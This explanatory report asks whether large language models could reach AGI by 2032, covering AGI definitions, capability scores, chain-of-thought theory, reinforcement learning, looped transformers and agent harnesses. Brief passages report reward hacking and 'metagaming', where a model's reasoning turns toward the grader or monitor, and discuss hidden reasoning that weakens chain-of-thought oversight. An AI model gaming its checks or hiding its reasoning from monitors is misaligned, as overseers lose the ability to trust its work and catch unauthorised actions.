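# Could today's large language models become AGI by 2032, and what would have to change in their design?

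## What the question asks, and how a language model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, though researchers disagree about how broad and how good those abilities must be, and whose abilities to compare them with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that within a decade AGI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Whether today's LLMs can become AGI between December 2026 and the end of 2032, just over six years, depends partly on engineering and partly on definitions, because people use "AGI"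 and, less obviously, "architecture" in several senses.

### From prompt to answer

LLMs work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a whole word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A program cuts the prompt into tokens, and the network looks up a vector for each, a list of thousands of numbers. This process loses information because the network receives a code for each chunk rather than its letters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the process "flawed and lossy" and points to the trouble models have with spelling.

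Almost every LLM is a transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It consists of a stack of layers, and what sets it apart is the attention step inside each one. There, every token's vector yields three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query $q_t$ of the token at position $t$ with the keys $k_s$ of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and blends the values $v_s$ in those shares:

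$$\text{out}_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. In the text "Marie dropped the glass and it", a large share of the attention at "it" can go to "glass". This adds information about the glass to the last vector, which the network uses to predict "broke". Another step in the layer then processes each vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps on the results.

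After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

What the network computes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of existing text and scores its predictions with this loss:

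$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens of the training text, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of one half, and 4.61 if the network gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, but a network gets better at predicting the next token by learning whatever regularities help, including grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Much of the debate about LLMs and AGI is about how far that process can go.

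A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better ones more probable. Sometimes people judge which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check judges them, for example by running tests on code the model wrote. This kind of training produced models that write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

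### What a model lacks on its own

After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Only the text in the context window changes from one use to the next. The context window holds the tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own earlier output.

A released model is therefore more like a mathematical function than an employee. It runs only when a program calls it, and it stops when the answer ends. Each call starts from the same weights and whatever text the program sends. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the application resends the whole conversation at every turn. Even if a million users correct the same mistake, the model will keep making it until someone trains a new version. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) calls such models "frozen" and compares their condition to amnesia.

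Commercial products hide much of this behind a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stored notes and repeated turns. A loop that keeps calling the model with the results of its last action makes it look continuously active, and a file of notes stands in for memory. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call such substitutions "capability contortions". Their main example is the use of very long context windows in place of long-term memory, which they say takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They favor continual learning, meaning lasting gains in knowledge and skill from experience after release, perhaps through a module that keeps adjusting the weights.

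### Two meanings of "architecture"

In the narrow sense, the architecture of an AI system is its network, meaning the layers, the attention step, and the way numbers flow from input to output. The broad sense also includes the training method and the harness. People switch between the two senses, which can change the answer to "do LLMs need a new architecture?"

Suppose that in 2031 a company sells a system that everyone agrees is AGI. It contains a transformer much like today's, but it updates its weights every night from the day's work and has an elaborate memory built around it. Two engineers could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether LLMs were enough, because its architecture is unchanged in the narrow sense but very different in the broad sense, which includes the nightly updates and the memory. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2024,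 when reinforcement learning turned existing language models into reasoning models, mainly through a change in training.

Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the bare model would not describe what people actually use. They add that the human brain is modular too. But they admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. For example, a test of memory for historical events measures only search skill if the system can look the events up. They say that, at a minimum, the people in the comparison group should get the same tools.

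In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Todd doubts a common reply to sceptics, that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right scaffolding. Some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill, and he adds that if nobody has built the scaffolding, nobody has AGI. The second point seems right for dating AGI's arrival, because missing scaffolding delays it just as a missing network layer would. But whether the gap is in scaffolding or raw skill matters a lot for what has to change. Better scaffolding is mostly a software project, and companies release new versions all the time, whereas nobody can schedule the invention of a new learning method.

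### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the phrase independently in 2001.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions and then proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one reaches at least the 90th percentile. Above these are levels for the 99th percentile and for beating every human, as *Characterizing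 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists them. To qualify for a level, a system must reach it on most non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. The comparison with skilled adults includes only people who have the relevant skill, so for English writing, only fluent, literate adults count. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging and thought "Competent" best matched many older ideas of AGI.

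The scale's main weakness is the word "most", because there is no agreed list of tasks to count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that no settled procedure governs changes to the levels or their benchmarks, which leaves revisions to somebody's discretion just when a verdict depends on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried for something one can add up. Their AGI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they break that down into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points. They leave out motor skills and touch on purpose; *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains of the underlying theory that did not make it into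 the test. The results for two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025, were these:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
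| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but the scores in three rows did not change. One of these was long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero. It covers abilities such as recalling yesterday's conversation, keeping to a user's preferences over time or carrying out a procedure learned last week.

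It is doubtful that GPT-5's score of 57 means it was "more than halfway" to AGI. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues more or less concede this. They write that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) accounts for the objection by using the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so one score near zero greatly lowers the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 per cent on the four parts of working memory, which gives an ordinary average of 43.8 and a geometric mean of 1.9. (A true zero would make the geometric mean exactly 0, so the calculation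 must replace it with a tiny number.) The geometric mean probably understates how useful GPT-5 was, but it may describe how *general* it was more accurately than 57 does.

Economic definitions of AGI judge a system by the work it can do instead of by a list of abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues credit this definition for focusing on results, but object that some intelligent activity has no clear market value and that a system may be able to do a job for years before law or custom lets it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject money as a measure altogether, because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

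The most demanding family of definitions requires an AI system to do everything a human mind can do. Three years after the levels paper, Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. They name ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and want to give private tests of each to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system below the human median on any faculty would have a significant weakness. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though a sample of ordinary adults contains few top surgeons or physicists. Some definitions are even stricter. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one under which AI must beat the smartest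 humans at every cognitive skill.

There seem to be no scores for current models. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the best-known score in this debate is for a model from August 2025, which is old for this field. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are largely missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In early 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would beat GPT-5, above all on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100% in every area.

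### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). But he granted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Fortune (2026) reported that he based his case largely on Astra's computer use, which lets it operate ordinary software through the screen, much as an office worker does.

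By the loosest definitions, he is right and has been for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that summer were already AGI because they could address so many subjects. In August 2025 the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It later declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that software now meets this definition.

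OpenAI's own charter sets a harder test, and the launch did not show whether GPT-6 Astra passes it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the results left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work. OpenAI did present a high score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system finds its way in unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says on OpenAI's launch page that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The foundation also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same magazine that the test covers one specific part of intelligence, and that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

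Walsh's bet of his hat is not a measurement, and lists of things AI cannot do go out of date quickly. Todd listed simple web navigation as a weakness in early 2026, and by September it was a selling point. But Astra could fall short of the standard of all human abilities for a reason unrelated to the eight-year-old's trick. Burnell and colleagues say that a robust system should learn and *retain* new skills over time. If Astra's weights are fixed after release, as those of nearly all LLMs are, it can do so only through notes and other aids in the harness. The ten-ability test raises the same problem. A system that looks up yesterday's conversation in a file would answer many of the memory questions correctly, but Hendrycks and colleagues would still suspect a contortion. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on which of the two meanings of architecture is used.

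Financial interests further confuse the discussion. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", and Walsh replied that the term matters a lot to a company that needs to raise funds.

### A working standard and three answers

In this report, AGI means a system that matches skilled people at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning a new job. A definition that systems already met in 2023, or one that only a superhuman machine could meet, would not help answer a question about the next six years. The comparison with skilled people comes from Morris and colleagues, and it fits here because employers hire for skill rather than at random. "Virtually all" is stricter than their "most", which would let a system qualify while lacking an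 entire cognitive ability. The definition includes learning a new job because a worker who has to be told everything again each morning is not doing the job. The standard applies to the whole system, including its harness, however it works internally, so a system that learns a job by keeping notes in a file meets the learning requirement.

Physical work counts separately from AGI here, as it does for Morris and colleagues. They warn, however, that some knowledge of the world may require a body, in which case robotics would be a means to AGI even though it is not part of the goal.

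There are roughly three answers to whether LLMs can meet this standard. The scaling-only answer is that the present design will meet it with more compute, data and training. The ten-ability scores offer some support for this, since a gain of thirty points in two years is fast. But Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gain mainly to image and audio support, a much larger context window and better mathematics, and at least the first two are new inputs, not just more scaling. The zero for memory storage is a bigger difficulty, because supporters of this view have to believe that longer contexts and better use of them will replace memory, or that jobs require less lasting learning than they seem to.

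The extension answer keeps the present core and adds specific parts. Khoja, who helped write the ten-ability definition, and Hiscott give a clear version of this answer. They sort advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think closing nearly every gap in GPT-5 would take only ordinary engineering, while continual learning would take a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift.

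Their evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others. Models have improved at spatial reasoning. On part of a benchmark called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The best models did little better than chance at judging whether the events in a video are physically possible. Their case there rests on the expectation that general progress will improve this ability too. On continual learning, they cite the big laboratories' interest and a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that one could update a model's weights while it works through a context. This shows that people have ideas for continual learning, but not that the ideas work.

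The replacement answer is that AGI needs a different core design or learning method. Khoja and Hiscott associate this answer with Yann LeCun's view that understanding how the physical world behaves may take more fundamental advances. Others doubt that predicting tokens is the right training objective. A transformer that keeps its pretraining and gains a way to update its weights afterwards is an extension, while a system that learns mainly by some other method, with a language model attached for conversation, is a replacement. Many designs could fall between these two.

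If scaling is enough, weak abilities should improve from one generation of models to the next without anyone adding a part for them. An ability that stays at zero, as memory storage did from GPT-4 to GPT-5, is evidence against that. It does not show whether today's design needs to be extended or replaced, because we would expect it in either case. To find that out, someone has to build the missing part, attach it to a present-day model, and measure whether the model gains the ability and keeps its old ones.

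## Reasoning: computation per token, written steps and recurrent designs

GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning on the ten-ability test, and GPT-5 scored 7. Between the two releases, developers learned to train LLMs to write out long chains of thought before answering. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits that technique with most of the recent advances in reasoning. Writing out the steps helps so much because of a limit in the transformer.

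### A fixed number of layers per token

A transformer sends each token through its stack of layers once. If the stack has 100 layers, the network does 100 rounds of attention and processing before it produces the next token, whether that token completes "the capital of France is" or a proof. A longer prompt gives each round more tokens to compare but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a text lists four swaps: positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 5. If a network that has to give the final order at once followed one swap per layer, 100 layers could handle only 100 swaps. It can handle more by merging swaps in pairs. The first two swaps combine into one rearrangement that moves the cup in position 3 to position 1, the cup in 5 to 3, and the cup in 1 to 5. The network can merge the last two swaps in the same round, because neither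 pair depends on the other. A second round combines the two results and gives B, A, E, D, C. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left to combine, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, though, while the number of layers is fixed.

If the model can write out its steps, it records the current order after each swap: CBADE, CBEDA, BCEDA, BAEDC. Each entry depends only on the previous one and a single swap, so the same few layers can compute every entry. The list can be as long as the context window allows.

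### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) formalize this intuition in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Their earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can count their inputs, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Tracking five cups is probably outside TC⁰, because it is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that most theorists believe, without proof, to be larger. With only four cups, circuits of this kind can track any number of swaps.

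For a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering an input of length $n$, they prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about $t(n)$ steps. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that some transformer solves with $t(n)$ written tokens, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. By the left half, a transformer can imitate a computer at a cost of one written token per step. The right half limits what it can gain by doing so. For different amounts of writing, the results are these:

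| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether most entries in a list are "yes" |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best | No known problem that benefits |
| About $n$ | Any tracking task with a fixed number of states | Five cups, which have 120 possible orders |
| About $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way links | A trip across a city of one-way streets |
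| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that computers solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

The proofs assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The left half of the formula also needs a slightly unusual form of normalisation and an idealised attention step that splits its weight equally among some tokens and ignores the rest, whereas real attention gives every token some weight. It shows only that suitable network weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical.

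*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and notes that an unlimited chain lets them simulate any Turing machine. The one-pass limit is poor evidence for the replacement answer because it applies to a model that has to answer at once, and nobody has to use a model that way. The limit does help explain why LLMs looked so weak at reasoning in 2023, when Merrill and Sabharwal cited evidence that GPT-4 did worse on problems that needed longer chains of dependent steps.

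### How training produces a useful chain of thought

A pretrained model can imitate worked solutions from its training text, but people rarely write down their false starts, so the text is a poor guide to how to find a solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model discover which ways of working lead to right answers. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave OpenAI confidence in training reasoning models at scale, in mid-2023.

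A common version of the method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, starts with the model writing a group of attempts at the same problem, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. A program checks the answers and gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then computes how far each attempt beat the group:

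$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Apart from some safeguards that keep each update small, the software changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

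where $x$ is the problem and $y_i$ the whole text of the attempt. This makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Nobody has to tell the model to check its arithmetic or back out of a dead end. Attempts that do so succeed more often, and the habit spreads. DeepSeek tried the method on a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

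If all eight attempts fail, though, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning can make it succeed often. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that base models, given very many attempts per problem, solved at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for longer training runs, whose limits depend partly on compute.

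This training method is still in use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

### Work that no program can grade

A program can run code or compare a number with the right answer, but it can't tell whether a negotiating strategy is wise or a research question is worth two years of work. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) points out that many real-world reasoning tasks are not verifiable, and cites mixed evidence on whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over to them. In one set of experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred to other domains better than training on example answers did. In another, the transfer was uneven, and rarer tasks needed training data of their own.

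Even where a check exists, it usually grades only the result, so an attempt in which two errors cancel out earns the full reward. Training also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem. And a model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. OpenAI's system card has a section on "metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning shifts from the task to the grader or monitor that will judge the work.

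Developers keep widening the range of work they can check. In training for computer use, as described by Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, the model gets a task and a screenshot, chooses clicks and keystrokes, gets a new screenshot, and continues until it succeeds or fails. That outcome serves as the reward. This brings much office work within reach of the method, but success is easier to define for filing an expense claim than for managing a team. Where success is hard to define, developers have to rely on transfer from tasks they can check, or on human and AI graders, which a model can learn to exploit. If AGI means handling virtually all cognitive tasks, this gap looks more serious than the one-pass limit, which has a known remedy.

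### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known case against reasoning models. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time and never a larger one onto a smaller. Solving it with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain point both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help much.

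Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came out within days. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution, but models still lost marks for not solving them. The longest Hanoi solutions also could not fit in the budget of 64,000 tokens. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, which leaves about two tokens per move. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one.

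These objections explain only part of the result. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, which fit easily in a model's output, yet the models failed there too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles were solvable, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when allowed to work in stages.

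Compounding errors explain much of this. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this compounding as an argument against next-token prediction in general, but the argument is weak when a system can correct its mistakes. In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a small LLM to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the current position and a strategy, asked for a single move, chose the answer by a vote across repeated calls, and started afresh for the next move. Their system did not have to find the strategy, but the result shows that failures on long puzzles were largely failures of execution, and that a harness can fix them.

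Alaswad and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They wrote the rules of a new game in ordinary language, turned them into a simulator, and compared LLMs that played from text with agents that had trained in the simulator and could read the exact state of the game. The agents won about 79% of games and the LLMs about 11%. The LLMs made illegal moves and lost track of the position, which is a real weakness. But the agents had both practice and a reliable record of the board, and the experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

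By 2026 the claim that LLMs cannot reason at all had become hard to defend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Recalling familiar text cannot produce such results. The more careful criticism, that models lose their place in long procedures when nothing outside them keeps track, has held up better. The remedy for that would be a better harness or memory, which fits the extension answer.

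### Designs that reason inside the network

A drawback of writing every intermediate step is that the text leaves out most of the content of the vector behind each token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector from which the model chose it contains thousands of numbers. The layers can still access their earlier internal results through attention, but the model feeds only the chosen token back into its first layer.

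Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024, feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The model produces a series of "continuous thoughts" this way before it returns to words. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by replacing written steps with continuous ones a few at a time. On a logic test that requires a search through many possible connections, it scored 97.0% with 14 tokens, against 77.5% with 49 tokens for a written chain of thought. One vector can apparently represent several possible next steps at once, while a sentence states only one. But on school mathematics problems, Coconut scored 34.1% and written reasoning 42.9%. Training is also awkward because the continuous thoughts have to be computed one after another, and transformers owe much of their success to training on all the tokens of a text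 at once.

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, add depth in a different place. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, define them by a block of layers that the network applies repeatedly with the same weights:

$$h_{r+1}=F_\theta(h_r),\qquad r=0,\dots,R-1$$

The vectors $h_r$ change from pass to pass, while $\theta$ stays the same. A block of 12 layers that runs twice does as many layer runs as 24 separate layers but stores half as many weights. The idea goes back to 2018. In Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion weights, the block has four layers, and training varied the number of passes so that users could choose it later. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, giving 192 layer runs with only 2.6 billion weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers found a third pass improved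 it slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation.

The clearest comparison in the survey is between a model that runs a 12-layer block twice and one with 24 separate layers, each trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, while the ordinary one averaged 29.3. But the looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and a value of 7.40 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to pick among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Repeating layers seems to help with calculation more than with storing facts, which makes sense if storing facts depends on how many weights a model has and calculation depends on how many times its layers run.

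Results from 2026 also show that training matters as much as the loop. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts only the predictions from the last pass. The RLTT method spreads the reward over all the passes, and raised Ouro's score on a set of 500 competition problems from 71.6% to 86.0% with the same limit on written tokens. Another new design, LLo-CoT, is closer to Coconut because a looped block refines a set of internal vectors before the model starts its answer.

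However, more passes don't reliably give better answers. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports "unreliable scaling behavior" when such models get extra loops, and singles out Ouro. Looping also doesn't save computation by itself. Nanbeige runs layers 44 times in total, which takes about as much calculation, and as much working memory for attention, as 44 separate layers would. Le and colleagues add that replacing separate layers with shared ones can make a model worse, so the case for looping is strongest when the number of weights has a fixed limit. Almost all of these experiments used small models.

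### Is a frontier model using loops?

OpenAI may have built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, as *The Information* reported in early September 2026, citing an anonymous source. Hashim notes that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report but wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks it is highly likely that Astra uses loops, but he considers this unconfirmed because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's remark equally well. He credits most of Astra's quality to better training and data.

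How much doubling a network's depth helps depends on the problem. If the network merges cup swaps in pairs, twice as many layers can handle the square of the number of swaps, a million instead of a thousand. But when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, doubling the depth only doubles the number of steps. Hashim concludes that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, which is probably right for hard problems.

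Models without recurrent loops are also getting better at reasoning without writing out steps. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining did better on problems when they were not allowed to write out steps. Some changes of architecture also helped. A post on the forum LessWrong by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the strong correlation between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning. Unwritten reasoning makes oversight harder, because developers read chains of thought to catch unauthorised actions.

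The link with perplexity supports the scaling-only answer, at least for reasoning. Better pretraining lets a model do more within a fixed number of layers, though it can't raise the theoretical limit. One looped model, however, reasoned better with a *worse* perplexity, so the loss alone doesn't determine how well a network calculates. Still, a design that gets the same answer with fewer written tokens mainly saves time and money. Written steps already let a transformer carry a calculation as far as its context window and budget allow, and so far no published result shows a kind of reasoning that AGI would need and only a looped model can do.

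## Acting over long tasks: the agent loop, tools and stored notes

Writing out its steps lets a model carry a calculation further, but most jobs also involve looking things up, making changes and checking whether they worked. An LLM only produces text, so other software, called a harness, has to turn that text into actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness.

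### The agent loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the site sometimes charges customers a cent too much.

1. The harness writes a prompt with the owner's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may use, such as searching files, editing them or running a command.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model reasons for a while and then writes a tool request in a fixed format, in this case a search of the shop's code for the word "round".
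3. The harness recognises the request, checks that the agent has permission and runs the search. The model itself never touches the files.
4. The harness adds the search results to the context and calls the model again.
5. The cycle continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool request, or until the work reaches a limit on time, tokens or money.

On later turns the model might read the pricing code, suspect that it rounds the item prices before adding them up, write a test that fails, fix the code and run the test again.

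The harness sends the record of earlier turns with every call, and this record grows quickly. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the record fills a million-token context window after 500 turns, which is not many for a job that takes days.

### What a long context costs

If the network had to process the whole record again at every turn, those 500 turns would require it to work through about 250 million tokens. Servers avoid this by keeping the keys and values that the attention step has already computed, in a store called the KV cache, so the network processes each token only once. The price is memory. Take a model with 60 layers, where each layer has 8 sets of keys and values (called key-value heads) of 128 numbers each, and each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes. One token then needs

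$$2\times 60\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=245{,}760\ \text{bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 246 kB for a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. A million tokens take about 246 GB, more than the memory of one Nvidia B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, and that is for a single user. The network also has to read through the store each time it produces a token.

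Eight key-value heads are already an economy. A model of this size might have 64 query heads, and if each had its own keys and values the cache would be eight times larger. Several newer designs save more:

| Design | Example | Cache for a million tokens in the 60-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key-value heads only | Many models since 2023 | 246 GB |
| Store one compressed vector per layer and rebuild keys and values from it | DeepSeek's models since 2024 (576 numbers per layer) | 69 GB |
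| Replace three attention layers in four with layers that keep a fixed-size summary | Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next | about 61 GB |
| Let five layers in six see only the last 1,024 tokens | Google's Gemma 3 | about 41 GB |

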